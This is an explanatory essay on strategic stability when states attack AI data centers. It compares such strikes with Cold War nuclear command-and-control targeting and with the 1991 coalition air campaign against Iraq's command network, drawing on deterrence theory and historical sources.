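# Military attacks on AI data centers and strategic stability

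## What AI compute is and what makes a crisis stable

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. In September 2025, War on the Rocks' *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (2025) described physical attack on data centers as a risk without precedent. In 2026, Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, and Russia and Ukraine struck each other's. In the most recent of these strikes, on the night of 2 December, Russian drones hit a site in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, according to CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026).

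Hackers had attacked data centers long before drones and missiles first struck them in 2026. In April 2024, Ukrainian hackers destroyed 300 terabytes of data at OwenCloud.ru, a Russian facility, and disrupted aerospace, oil and telecommunications firms, according to War on the Rocks. *Clouds of war* (2026), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), counts the Gulf strikes of 1 March as the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centers in a military operation. The United States responded by attacking an Iranian data center, according to Egypt Independent, which reported that the two countries had attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region.

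AI compute consists of the specialized chips, and the power, cooling and networks they need, that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. Armed forces use some of it for decision-support systems, software that helps commanders find targets, compare plans or simulate outcomes. Destroying an enemy's compute may therefore slow its planning, and a state that fears such an attack may decide to act first. How seriously to take this danger between nuclear powers depends partly on how data centers work and partly on ideas from deterrence theory.

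### The parts of an AI data center

An AI data center holds rows of cabinets, called racks, filled with graphics processing units (GPUs) or other chips designed for AI. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) describes a standard rack as four servers with 32 GPUs in total, and gives the power draw of an AI rack as 30 to 250 kilowatts. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, put a rack of ordinary processors at 5 to 15 kilowatts. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling. An older data center therefore has to be rebuilt before it can take over the work of a lost AI site.

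Power usually comes from the local grid, with batteries and industrial-scale generators for blackouts. Some owners build their own supply. OpenAI's Stargate program, for example, has seven sites in the United States, and *OpenAI Stargate*, by the research institute Epoch AI, finds that plans for at least three include on-site natural gas plants. An internal network links the chips so that thousands can work on one computation, and fiber-optic lines carry questions in and answers out.

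All of these parts have to work at once, as Connor Martin, a fellow at an American foreign-policy institute, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (October 2026). He writes that data centers are vulnerable because of their size, their fixed locations and the integrated nature of their systems. According to the summary of his argument in Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?*, damage to power distribution or cooling can disable a facility whose servers are intact. A stopped data center may therefore still hold working chips and may return to service after repairs. Early reports of an attack seldom make clear whether the chips were destroyed or the facility was only stopped. When CNews wrote about Dnipro, neither the extent of the damage nor the owner's prospect of repairing it had been disclosed.

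### Large, fixed, hard to hide and slow to replace

An average data center covers about 100,000 square feet, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, and those that train leading AI models can be far larger. Power is a more common measure of size. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs it for the AI company Anthropic. It can supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computers, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch AI's figures are estimates, and it expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The sites that armies have hit so far are much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* puts the capacity of the Kaluga facility, Russia's largest, at 63 megawatts,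 about a sixteenth of New Carlisle's.

An AI data center cannot move away from a threat, and it can be built only where it can get plentiful electricity, cooling and high-capacity network lines. Its location also determines who can reach it. Vogt and Kollars observe in a Modern War Institute article that most American and Chinese data centers lie within their own countries' borders, which protects them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". The Gulf data centers did not have this protection from Iran.

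Researchers disagree about how hard data centers are to hide. UNIDIR calls the largest ones difficult to hide and compares them to small cities, and Brookings calls data centers costly to conceal. Epoch AI's *Methodology* provides good practical evidence for this view. It explains how analysts follow a site through satellite images from land clearing to finished roofs, then count the cooling units to estimate its power. But *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, calls concealment "relatively straightforward at any scale", because an owner can generate power off the grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) similarly argues that data centers disguised as ordinary industrial buildings are relatively easy to hide, because the equipment arrives in ordinary shipments and the staff attract no notice. According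 to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), analysts using satellite images probably cannot tell an AI site from another data center, and may confuse data centers with other industrial buildings unless they can identify the cooling equipment.

Much of this disagreement comes from thinking about different owners. Companies announce their sites and apply for permits, which an enemy can read, while a government that set out to hide a cluster from the beginning would do neither. So concealment hardly matters in a war against known commercial sites, but it matters a great deal to any strategy that depends on finding every large cluster a rival has. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI deliberately leaves out most small and older sites, so the remaining compute is not necessarily hidden,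 but a planner who wanted certainty would have to account for it.

Destroyed data centers are slow and expensive to replace. Rachyl Jones's Semafor article *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (2026) reports an estimate of one and a half to three years to build one above ground and more than three years to build underground. According to Epoch AI, the biggest AI companies take under two years to turn empty land into an operating site, at a typical cost of $29 billion per gigawatt (Epoch AI, 2025). A country at war might wait longer. Large transformers, which lower the grid's high voltage for the site, are one bottleneck. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* gives delivery times of more than two years in one passage and more than four in another. Chips are another bottleneck, especially for a state under export controls. Russia, for example,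 will struggle to replace the American processors in the Yandex data centers that Ukraine struck.

### Training and inference as targets

Training is the computation that produces a model, and it often takes months on one large cluster. Each chip works on a share of the data, and the chips must keep combining their results, which requires very fast connections between them. Developers therefore concentrate training in a few places, and Epoch AI notes that a bigger single site makes it easier to train a more capable model. Inference means running the finished model to get answers, plans or simulations. A single request needs only a few chips, so an operator can keep copies of the model in many buildings and send each request to one with spare capacity.

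Destroying the compute that trains a model has a different effect from destroying the compute that runs it. Suppose an army uses an AI model to compare plans, and the cluster that trained the model burns down. The army can still use the model the next day, because copies run elsewhere. Its country has lost a future model or some months of progress towards one, perhaps less if the developer saved the state of the unfinished run at another site. The loss grows with time. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace held through a two-year reconstruction, a record-holding cluster rebuilt to its old size would have about a tenth of the new record holder's capacity.

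When an attack stops inference, soldiers and officials who rely on the model immediately stop receiving answers, much as Russians lost payments and navigation when Ukraine hit Yandex. But the operator can often restore inference from another site, which is rarely possible for training. According to Mint, small facilities near users can take over some processing but cannot replace the clusters that train advanced models. An attacker who wants an effect during the present war has reason to target inference, but will probably have to hit many sites to make the effect last. An attacker who fears what a rival may build in two years has reason to target training, which takes place at fewer sites.

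Training and deployment can share a data center. Epoch AI defines AI data centers as places that companies may use to experiment on, train and deploy models, and one site can divide its chips among several customers. A strike meant to delay a future model could therefore shut down a service that an army is using at the time, and the army's commanders would have little way to tell which effect the attacker intended.

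### Availability zones and failover

Cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, already plan for the loss of a building. They divide each region they serve into availability zones. Each zone is one or more data centers with separate power and networks, meant to keep running if other zones fail. When a site fails, the operator moves its work to a surviving one, which is called failover. Amazon designed its zones for disasters such as floods and earthquakes, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*, but they can also help after a military strike.

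This design is less reliable in war, because an attacker may deliberately hit several separate sites in the same night, which accidents seldom do. A reserve in another region or country is safer. Chris Stokel-Walker's article for Scientific American, which appeared in Ukrainian as *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, describes how a Russian attack on 23 September 2026 destroyed the Kyiv data center of MiroHost, a web hosting company. Only about one client in twenty suffered, because MiroHost had reserved enough capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. A military AI service would find this harder to do, because it would need spare AI chips, which are scarce, while websites run on ordinary servers that are easy to rent.

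It would also need permission to move. Some governments require data to stay inside the country, which rules out a foreign reserve. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the biggest cloud companies can shift work between regions fairly quickly, but that this advantage disappears where governments have built classified systems deeply into commercial ones. Users must also be able to reach the surviving site. Ukraine moved its data to foreign clouds in 2022 to protect it from Russian missiles, but the Atlantic Council (2026) argues that this made the country wholly dependent on network links that Russia contests.

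### The vocabulary of stability and coercion

Command and control means the people, sensors, communications and computers through which a state directs its forces. It includes the radar crew that reports an aircraft, the officer who decides to fire and the radio that carries the order to a missile battery. Data centers are part of it to the extent that the state uses them for these functions.

Strategic stability means that rival powers have little incentive to strike first or to race for arms that would let them do so. If two states each keep nuclear missiles on submarines that the other cannot find, neither can escape retaliation by attacking first. Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns the pressure to strike first during a crisis. Two air forces that park their planes in the open within each other's range have little crisis stability, since whichever waits may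 lose its planes on the ground. AI compute could create the same pressure if a state believed that its war plans depended on a few data centers and that the enemy would hit them in the first hours. Reliable failover to backup systems would reduce that pressure, as would commanders who can work without the software.

Entanglement means that the same systems serve both nuclear and conventional tasks, or both military and civilian ones, so that an attack on one looks like an attack on the other. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon's cloud program and its network for linking sensors to commanders run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. UNIDIR adds that the data centers an army relies on may be in neutral states, so a strike on them would extend the war into another country.

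A state can coerce another by denial, which makes the enemy's action fail, or by punishment, which inflicts or threatens harm that outweighs what the enemy would gain. Russia justified the Dnipro strike as denial when its defense ministry claimed that the site helped Ukraine's forces process intelligence and satellite images. Vogt and Kollars, in the Modern War Institute article, interpret Iran's strikes mainly as punishment, because they hurt American companies and their customers in the Gulf and threatened further harm. One strike can serve both purposes, but a government may prefer to describe it as denial, since the legality of a target depends partly on whether it contributes to military action.

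A preventive attack aims to stop a danger expected later, while a preemptive attack responds to one thought to be imminent. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, because any Iraqi bomb was still years away. Israel's attack on Egypt's airfields in June 1967 is the usual example of preemption, although historians dispute how close an Egyptian attack was. A strike on an AI training cluster would normally be preventive, while a strike on the inference compute that an army is about to use in battle would be closer to preemption.

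Cases as different as a Cold War missile plan and a drone strike on a bank's servers can be compared by asking what the attacker wanted to achieve, whether the loss of computing achieved it, and how the other side responded. Evidence of the aim usually comes from the attacker, who has legal and political reasons to claim a military one. The effect is harder to establish, because the side that lost the computers has reason to play down the damage, and an army may suffer for reasons unrelated to its software. The response is often the easiest to observe and bears most directly on stability. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, for example, Ukraine hit Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers.

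## Nuclear command and control as a target in the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union spent much of the Cold War planning how to destroy each other's nuclear command and control, the systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Neither tried it, so the evidence consists of war plans, engineering estimates and arguments about how frightened leaders would behave. Those arguments concern whether threatening such a target makes an enemy more cautious or quicker to fire, so they are also relevant to other targets that matter mainly because weapons depend on them.

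In *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (1985), Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US defense secretary, divides the system into command posts, sensors, communications links and procedures. In his account, leaders in a command post need warning displays, communications terminals, codes and a trained staff. Sensors would report the incoming missiles, the president would choose a response, and the order would travel by telephone line, satellite or radio to missile crews, bombers and submarines. Any of these steps could fail. In the summer of 1980, a faulty component at the air defense command post in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, generated false warnings of a Soviet missile attack. The United States came nowhere near war because the signals changed erratically and the world was calm, but Carter thought a subtler fault in a tense period could be more troublesome.

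### Why planners wanted to strike it

Neither superpower could count on destroying all of the other's missiles, especially those on submarines at sea. But missile crews waited for orders, and the posts and transmitters that carried those orders were far fewer than the missiles. Attacking them might limit the damage to the attacker's own country, since some of the enemy's weapons would never be launched. Even partial success might prevent a coordinated reply, because surviving crews would fire late, at the wrong targets or in small groups. In *The Three-Body Problem*, Eric Edelman (2026), a former US under secretary of defense, calls decapitation, an attack meant to kill the leadership or cut it off from its forces, the only plausible theory of victory in a nuclear war.

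American planners also thought that the threat would help deter the Soviet Union. According to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), a 1978 Pentagon review concluded that Soviet leaders had a concept of victory in nuclear war. If so, the United States could deter them by threatening the forces they would need to win and their control over those forces. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading specialist on the Soviet Union, suspected that his colleagues were reading too much into Soviet military writing. He pointed out that Soviet readers of American military writing could easily reach the same conclusion about the United States. Studies since the Cold War support his doubts, suggesting that Soviet leaders knew neither side could win.

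President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59) on 25 July 1980. Two White House aides, Odom and Welch (1980), had sent a final draft forward for signature that May in *Nuclear Employment PD*. The draft required planners to be able to direct most of the first American response at "military and control targets", which included Soviet nuclear forces, military command and communications, other armed forces, and factories that directly supported military operations. Separate options covered the Soviet political control system and industry in general, and the president could order those attacks at once or withhold them for a long time. The draft also required the American command system to survive and endure, on the ground that strategic stability depended on this as much as on the size of the arsenals. The draft did not explain why Soviet command posts would not matter to stability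 in the same way.

PD-59 changed less than newspapers suggested when the story leaked that August. Guidance from 1974 had already listed leadership targets, and American war plans had always given priority to military targets. The leak still caused alarm. Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be there "to turn off the war" if the United States had destroyed the Soviet command centers. Shulman feared that the publicity would make Soviet leaders feel more vulnerable and make the balance less stable.

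President Reagan replaced PD-59 in October 1981 with a directive that tried to solve Stone's problem. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy* ranked Soviet national leaders and their control structure second among targets, after nuclear forces. It also required planners to design options that would spare those leaders and that structure for a protracted period, so that Moscow would still have the control and the incentive to seek an end to the war. But the command system of the Soviet nuclear forces stayed in the first group of targets, so Soviet leaders might have had to negotiate while losing contact with the weapons they were supposed to restrain.

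### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gives the best-known account of how such a threat could start a war that nobody wants. He begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may fear that the other will shoot first, and may also fear that the other fears the same of him. He asks whether these fears could lead calm, rational people to reason themselves into shooting.

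Schelling's model has two countries, each of which can attack or wait. Peace is worth 1 to each. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. In his example *h* is 0.5, so both countries prefer peace. He then adds a probability *P* that the other country will attack even though it should not, through irrationality, a misjudgment of its interests or an accident.

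The expected payoff is (1 − *P*) − *hP* for a country that waits and *h*(1 − *P*) for one that attacks, so attacking is better only when *P* is greater than 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.5 and *P* is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so the country waits. If *P* is 0.6, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2, so it attacks. The other country can make the same calculation, so it attacks too.

Schelling first found that fear does not feed on itself if both countries know the two probabilities, contrary to the intuition he began with. Either the risk from one side is already large enough to justify an attack by the other, or both sides know it is too small and have nothing further to fear.

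The spiral returns once the countries rely on imperfect warning. A warning system can miss a real attack, or it can mistake seagulls for bombers and provoke a launch. For a given amount of money, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. A country that grows more afraid of surprise attack will respond to weaker evidence, which increases the chance that it attacks by mistake. Its rival notices this and makes its own warning system more sensitive too. Schelling calls this the rational counterpart of two nervous people with guns. The adjustments may level off or keep growing, depending on the numbers involved.

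Vulnerable command posts increase the value of surprise, because an attacker who cuts the victim's communications can expect a weaker reply. If *h* rose from 0.5 to 0.9, a 10 percent risk of attack would be enough to favor striking first, compared with 50 percent before. Vulnerable command posts also leave less time to check a warning, because the people checking it may be killed first.

The figures are only illustrations, and a nuclear war would probably be ruinous for both sides. Schelling's more general formula allows for this by comparing what a country loses by attacking one that would have kept the peace with what it loses by waiting for one that attacks. The first loss would have been enormous for both superpowers, which helps to explain how they lived with so much suspicion. Decapitation was dangerous because it could make a country think it had less to lose by attacking and more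 to lose by waiting.

### How few weapons might have been enough

Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, argued in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981) that the American command system could not direct a limited nuclear war. According to Lin's (1983) summary, Ball estimated that the Soviet Union could use 2 percent of its warheads to damage the system too badly for a coordinated and measured response. Satellites depended on a few unprotected ground stations, and the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude explosions could damage electronics over a wide area. The American terminals of the hot line to Moscow were inside the command centers, so an attack on Washington could cut off negotiations just when leaders needed them.

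Others shared Ball's doubts. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London thought leaders were unlikely to keep full control of events beyond 50 to 100 nuclear detonations, according to the newspaper report *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*. In *Nuclear Decapitation* (1981), the American political scientist John Steinbruner estimated that fewer than 100 well-placed weapons could destroy control over individual commanders, and that 50 would probably be enough to prevent the United States from directing its forces to any coherent purpose.

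Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued in his book *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that the number of missiles that would survive a first strike meant little if nobody could send the order to launch them. Analysts usually judged the nuclear balance by that number.

These estimates agree closely, but they are less independent than they look because they were based on much the same information about the same system. Nobody could check them by experiment, because the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests ruled out full-scale trials of electromagnetic pulse and no exercise could reproduce the confusion of a nuclear attack.

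In Lin's summary, Ball accepted that the order to retaliate could still reach American forces after a decapitation attack. Steinbruner expected some bomber, submarine and missile crews to do terrible damage on their own. The attacker would have disrupted the victim's control of its weapons but could still be hit by them, which is why critics thought command and control the most dangerous target to attack. Ashton Carter noted that the Reagan administration wanted to be able to end a nuclear war on favorable terms while American military leaders talked of attacking the Soviet leadership. He asked who would then be left to cooperate in ending the war.

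Ball concluded that leaders would be deterred from starting even a limited exchange and that the West should rely more on conventional forces. The Reagan administration drew a different lesson and announced a five-year, $18 billion program to strengthen the command system, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Strategist calls limited nuclear war 'nonsense'*. The program shows that officials accepted much of Ball's diagnosis. Ball replied that an attacker could cancel out such improvements at relatively little expense.

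### Launching early and delegating authority

The problem was acute because missiles could arrive quickly. Ashton Carter estimated that a land-based missile would take 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine off the American coast about 10. The president's airborne command post, a converted Boeing 747, was hard to target in the air but needed several minutes to take off. As a safeguard, the Strategic Air Command had kept at least one other command plane, with a general on board, in the air at all times since 1961. Ball estimated that such aircraft could stay up for only about three days.

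A government in this position could launch under attack, which means firing its land-based missiles after sensors report an attack but before the warheads arrive. Ball expected leaders to feel pressure to use their weapons before they lost the means to control them. According to the National Security Archive, PD-59 included an option to launch under attack because Defense Secretary Harold Brown wanted one, although Odom and Welch considered it "operationally a very dangerous thing". Reagan's directive repeated that the United States would not rely on launch under attack, but told planners to leave the Soviets uncertain about this.

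The danger is greatest for missiles, because nobody can recall them. Bombers that took off on warning would turn back if no further order came, and submarines did not need rapid communications or reliable warning. To remove the pressure altogether, Blair proposed in 1985 that the United States adopt a policy of "no immediate second use", waiting at least a day before retaliating, and build a command system able to last that long. His advice did not prevail, and *Loose Cannons* (Blair 2020) still lists launch on warning among the contingencies for which American forces prepare.

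Leaders could also delegate authority in advance, so that commanders could fire if the president was dead or out of reach. President Eisenhower approved such instructions in 1959, and the National Security Archive has published presidential documents on what officials called "pre-delegated" use. Delegation makes decapitation less attractive because killing the president no longer prevents retaliation, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war. Ashton Carter describes a conflict between negative control, under which nobody fires without an order, and positive control, under which everybody responds reliably to a genuine one. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* warns that states with vulnerable command systems may try to protect their arsenals in ways that set off an arms race or an accidental or unauthorized nuclear war.

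The Soviet Union responded with Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Much of what is public about it comes from former Soviet officers whom the journalist David Hoffman interviewed for *The Dead Hand* (2009). Leaders could switch the system on during a crisis if they feared an attack. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and ground shocks. If explosions had occurred and contact with the General Staff had been lost, a few duty officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast firing orders to the missiles. According to Hoffman, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but kept people in the last step. Ashton Carter describes a similar American idea, in which a rocket would carry a recording of the president's order high enough for the forces to receive it.

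Perimeter was stabilizing in that a leader who was unsure about a warning could switch it on and wait, because retaliation no longer depended on his survival. By Schelling's reasoning, this made waiting less dangerous. But the system also relied on the judgment of isolated officers acting on sensor readings. Because Soviet leaders kept it secret, it could not discourage an American first strike. Blair described it publicly only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

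### The ABM Treaty and satellites

Schelling's 1960 essay *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, republished as Schelling (2005), argues that military cooperation with potential enemies can improve a country's own military posture. His argument suggests that a country may gain from protecting its enemy's ability to retaliate. He compares the two sides to distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because they can do business only if both have one.

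The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited missile defenses on the reasoning that they could make a first strike more tempting. A defense too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the smaller, disorganized retaliation of a country that had lost its command posts and many of its missiles. The treaty allowed each side two defended areas with no more than 100 interceptors in each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The Soviet Union chose to defend Moscow, while the United States built a site in North Dakota and soon closed it. Both countries otherwise remained open to retaliation, and some writers now believe that this kind of vulnerability also deters AI projects. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

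Article XII of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with each other's "national technical means of verification", chiefly satellites, and from deliberately hiding activities to defeat them. These rules let each side check the other's compliance. An agreement on offensive missiles signed the same day contained the same rules. In 1971 the two governments had also agreed to notify each other at once of any sign of interference with their missile warning systems.

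These rules worked partly because both sides benefited from them every day and each could usually tell if the other broke them. They did not protect command posts in wartime. The ABM Treaty was in force when President Carter signed PD-59 and did not prevent him from doing so.

### Comparing a command post with an AI data center

| | Nuclear command post, around 1980 | AI data center |
|---|---|---|
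| Location | Known fixed sites, some underground, and aircraft | Fixed buildings, usually in known places |
| Users | National leaders and military staff | Mostly companies and civilians, with some armed forces |
| Owner | The state | Usually a private company, sometimes a foreign one |
| Part in a nuclear launch | Issues or relays the order | No direct part |
| After its loss | Alternate posts take over if they survive | Inference may move elsewhere, while training usually stops |

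The Christian Science Monitor quotes Ball describing communications facilities as "large, fixed, and soft". That description fits an AI data center even better than it fitted a Cold War command system, which was partly underground or in the air. His argument about cost also applies to data centers, since a company must spend far more to protect or rebuild a site than an attacker spends to damage it.

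The pressure to strike first should be weaker, however, because a nuclear power that loses its data centers can still retaliate. Its submarine crews do not need an AI model to fire. In Schelling's model, losing compute raises the value of surprise only to the extent that the victim fights worse without compute. Stone's objection is also much weaker here, since the leaders who could end the war would still be alive and able to talk to each other.

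This makes each attack less dangerous but probably makes attacks more likely. Fear of nuclear retaliation protected command posts throughout the Cold War, and data centers have no comparable protection. Ukraine has already struck several data centers in Russia, a nuclear power, and Russia has kept its response conventional.

Civilian use of data centers complicates the response to an attack. A strike on a command post would have been clearly military, but a strike on a data center may stop bank payments as well as an army's software. Ball expected even a few nuclear strikes to put leaders under intense public pressure, either from people who wanted retaliation or from people horrified by the deaths. A data center strike kills far fewer people but can disrupt millions of lives, so a government may also face strong public pressure for or against retaliation, even if the military loss is small.

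Private ownership of data centers affects how well a country prepares for attacks on them. The United States kept a command plane in the air for decades because the government decided it was necessary and paid for it. A cloud company normally builds only as much spare capacity as its customers will pay for. However, a data center's work is much easier to move than a president, so a government that paid for spare chips elsewhere would get some of the protection that airborne command posts were meant to provide.

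A training cluster has no real counterpart in the nuclear command system, because destroying it would not weaken the forces fighting at the time. Commercial data centers would most resemble nuclear command targets if a state ran its nuclear warning or planning software in them. An attack on them could then look like the start of a decapitation strike, even if the attacker meant only to slow a conventional army.

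## The 1991 attack on Iraq's command network and the doctrines that followed

Nobody has ever attacked a superpower's nuclear command posts, but in 1991 the United States and its allies spent six weeks attacking Iraq's command system. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the coalition fought from 17 January to 28 February to drive the Iraqi army out. For the first 39 days it relied almost entirely on air power. Besides Iraqi troops, it bombed the offices, telephone exchanges, broadcasting stations and power plants that Saddam Hussein's government used to run the country and the war.

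The most thorough account of the attack is the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). Eliot Cohen of Johns Hopkins University directed its staff, who had the coalition's mission records but no Iraqi ones, and so knew much more about what the coalition bombed than about how Iraqi leaders coped. The American military analyst William Arkin tried to fill that gap in *Baghdad* (1997). He visited the city twice after the war, inspected nearly every target there and interviewed Iraqi officials.

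### Warden's five rings

The plan grew out of the ideas of Colonel John Warden, who led an Air Force planning group in the Pentagon. In August 1990 he briefed an early version, called Instant Thunder, to General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the region. *Out of the Web and Into the Revolution* (Riggins, 1995) explains that Warden modeled an enemy as a system of five rings. Leadership is at the center, surrounded in order by "organic essentials" such as electricity and oil, infrastructure such as railways and bridges, the population, and the armed forces.

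An army usually has to fight through the outer ring before it can threaten the center. Warden argued that aircraft could attack the center directly and strike the other rings at the same time, which he called parallel warfare. The Air Force officer David Fadok describes the goal as physical paralysis. A government that cannot receive reports or send orders can make little use of its divisions, even if they are intact. Simultaneous strikes also give the enemy less time to repair one loss before the next.

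The planners used this scheme to draw up eight categories of "strategic" targets, including leadership, telecommunications, electricity, oil and bridges. According to the U.S. Air Force survey, these categories received only about 15 percent of the coalition's strikes on surface targets. President George H. W. Bush ruled out direct attacks on the Iraqi population.

The planners changed their goal for the leadership strikes. In September 1990 a group under Brigadier General Buster Glosson proposed the "decapitation" of the regime, which was meant to lead to a new government. Bush did not support an open attempt to kill Saddam, and the planners realized that it would probably fail because Saddam moved constantly. By October they were aiming to destroy his command and control and disrupt his contact with the Iraqi people.

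The U.S. Air Force survey adopts an even more modest standard, the "disruption and dislocation" of the government. It argues that the strikes would count as a total failure amid an overwhelming victory if they were judged by whether they killed Saddam or cut him off completely. This choice of standard is a little too convenient, because the survey's staff made it after they knew the result. But the evidence from the first night supports it, since the coalition usually sent only one precision weapon to each place where Saddam was likely to be.

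### The attacks on telephones, broadcasting and electricity

F-117 stealth aircraft and Tomahawk cruise missiles carried out most of the attacks on Baghdad. Arkin counted only 330 weapons, weighing 287 tons, aimed at the capital in the whole war, although television pictures of anti-aircraft fire gave an impression of massive bombing. By comparison, American aircraft dropped about 15,000 tons on Hanoi in 11 days in 1972. Glosson feared that politicians would stop the war within days, so he spread his bombs thinly, sending one or two to a typical target instead of eight.

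The coalition carried out nearly 850 strikes on leadership and telecommunications targets across Iraq, 480 of them with precision weapons. The planners understood some of these targets well. Western companies had built much of the Iraqi network, and the planners knew that the switching equipment in Baghdad's Al Karakh telephone exchange was on the top two floors. F-117s hit the exchange on the first and fifth days, destroying its microwave tower and a quarter of those floors.

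By the end of the second week, Iraq's national network had still not collapsed. Buried coaxial cables, microwave relays and fiber-optic lines connected Baghdad to the south, so Iraqi engineers had other routes when one failed. The planners began looking for smaller and more distant targets, including relay stations, cable vaults and bridges that they suspected of carrying fiber-optic lines. According to the U.S. Air Force survey, their list of telecommunications and command targets grew from 56 to 146, partly because they added the headquarters of Iraqi ground forces. In the last week before the ground offensive, they were still receiving proposals for new targets that might cut Baghdad off from Kuwait.

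Tomahawk missiles attacked the Defense Ministry's computer center in Baghdad on 18 January. This was an early attack on military computing, but it probably achieved little. Arkin found that Iraqis had removed computers, records and spare parts from control facilities throughout the country, and that ministers and key staff had left their usual buildings before the war began.

The electricity network failed much faster than the telephone network, and the lights in Baghdad went out on the first night. The planners wanted to force the government, its computerized telephone exchanges and its air defenses onto backup power, and the coalition bombed oil facilities partly to cut off fuel for the generators. The coalition attacked most of the 25 largest power stations, but American intelligence analysts concluded after the war that losing just a few large stations at once would probably have shut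 down the whole grid.

Some of the weapons used against Iraq's power plants short-circuited electrical equipment without leaving much visible damage, and analysts were used to judging an attack from photographs of wreckage. A dark city suggested that a plant had stopped but did not prove it. The U.S. Air Force survey suggests that this uncertainty helps to explain why aircraft also hit many of the plants with explosives.

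Crews were supposed to spare the generator halls so that Iraq could recover quickly after the war, but often hit them in the first week. Barton Gellman (1991) reported in The Washington Post that the allies had pursued some of their military aims by disabling Iraqi society at large. Iraqi officials told Arkin that emergency generators had met the government's most important needs. If the officials were right, civilians suffered most from the loss of power, because their water supply also depended on it.

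### The Al Firdos bunker

Al Firdos was one of ten bunkers in the Baghdad suburbs that planners regarded as secondary leadership shelters. They did not bomb any of the ten in the first weeks of the war because they did not think Iraq was using them. An intelligence bulletin of 8 February reported that a command bunker might have become active. In the early hours of 13 February, two F-117s each dropped a 2,000-pound laser-guided bomb on the same point of the Al Firdos roof.

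Families had been sleeping on the upper level. Iraqi sources claimed 200 to 300 civilian deaths, including more than 100 children, while Air Force Magazine's *30 Years After Desert Storm* gives a range of 200 to 400. The U.S. Air Force survey, relying on wartime records and an interview with one of the planners, concludes that the planners had no sign that civilians were inside. Arkin estimates that the attack killed about as many civilians as the previous month of bombing.

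Television showed the bodies within hours, and Schwarzkopf began personally reviewing every target in central Baghdad. Arkin writes that Washington also insisted on approving targets in the city. F-117s flew 37 strikes against Baghdad on 13 February, their highest total of the war, then ten the next day and none until 19 February. Some restraint had begun earlier. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already told Schwarzkopf that bombing the city's bridges was not worth the risk.

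After the two bombs accurately hit their target, the planners paused attacks on leadership targets until the final week of the war. This pause protected the Iraqi leadership more than its air defenses had. On the last day of the war, aircraft dropped 21 bombs on the empty headquarters of the ruling Ba'ath party.

### Degraded, but not paralyzed

The U.S. Air Force survey concludes that when the ground offensive began on 24 February, the regime's ability to function was "neither paralyzed nor broken". American intelligence still listed about 45 leadership and telecommunications targets as working. Earlier that month, according to Arkin, the CIA had judged Baghdad's secure communications with the army in Kuwait only "moderately degraded". Saddam continued to speak to Iraqis by radio throughout the war, and on 25 February he apparently managed to order his troops to withdraw.

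Simple substitutes helped the regime survive. The Defense Ministry moved into a building belonging to the Ministry of Youth, and the president's office worked from another ministry, about 200 feet from a bridge the coalition had bombed. Saddam also sent orders by courier and met his commanders in person, as he had done during Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s. Warden claimed that the bombing had reduced him to a command system little better than Wellington's at Waterloo. Arkin replied that this view reflected an American dependence on electronics that Saddam did not share.

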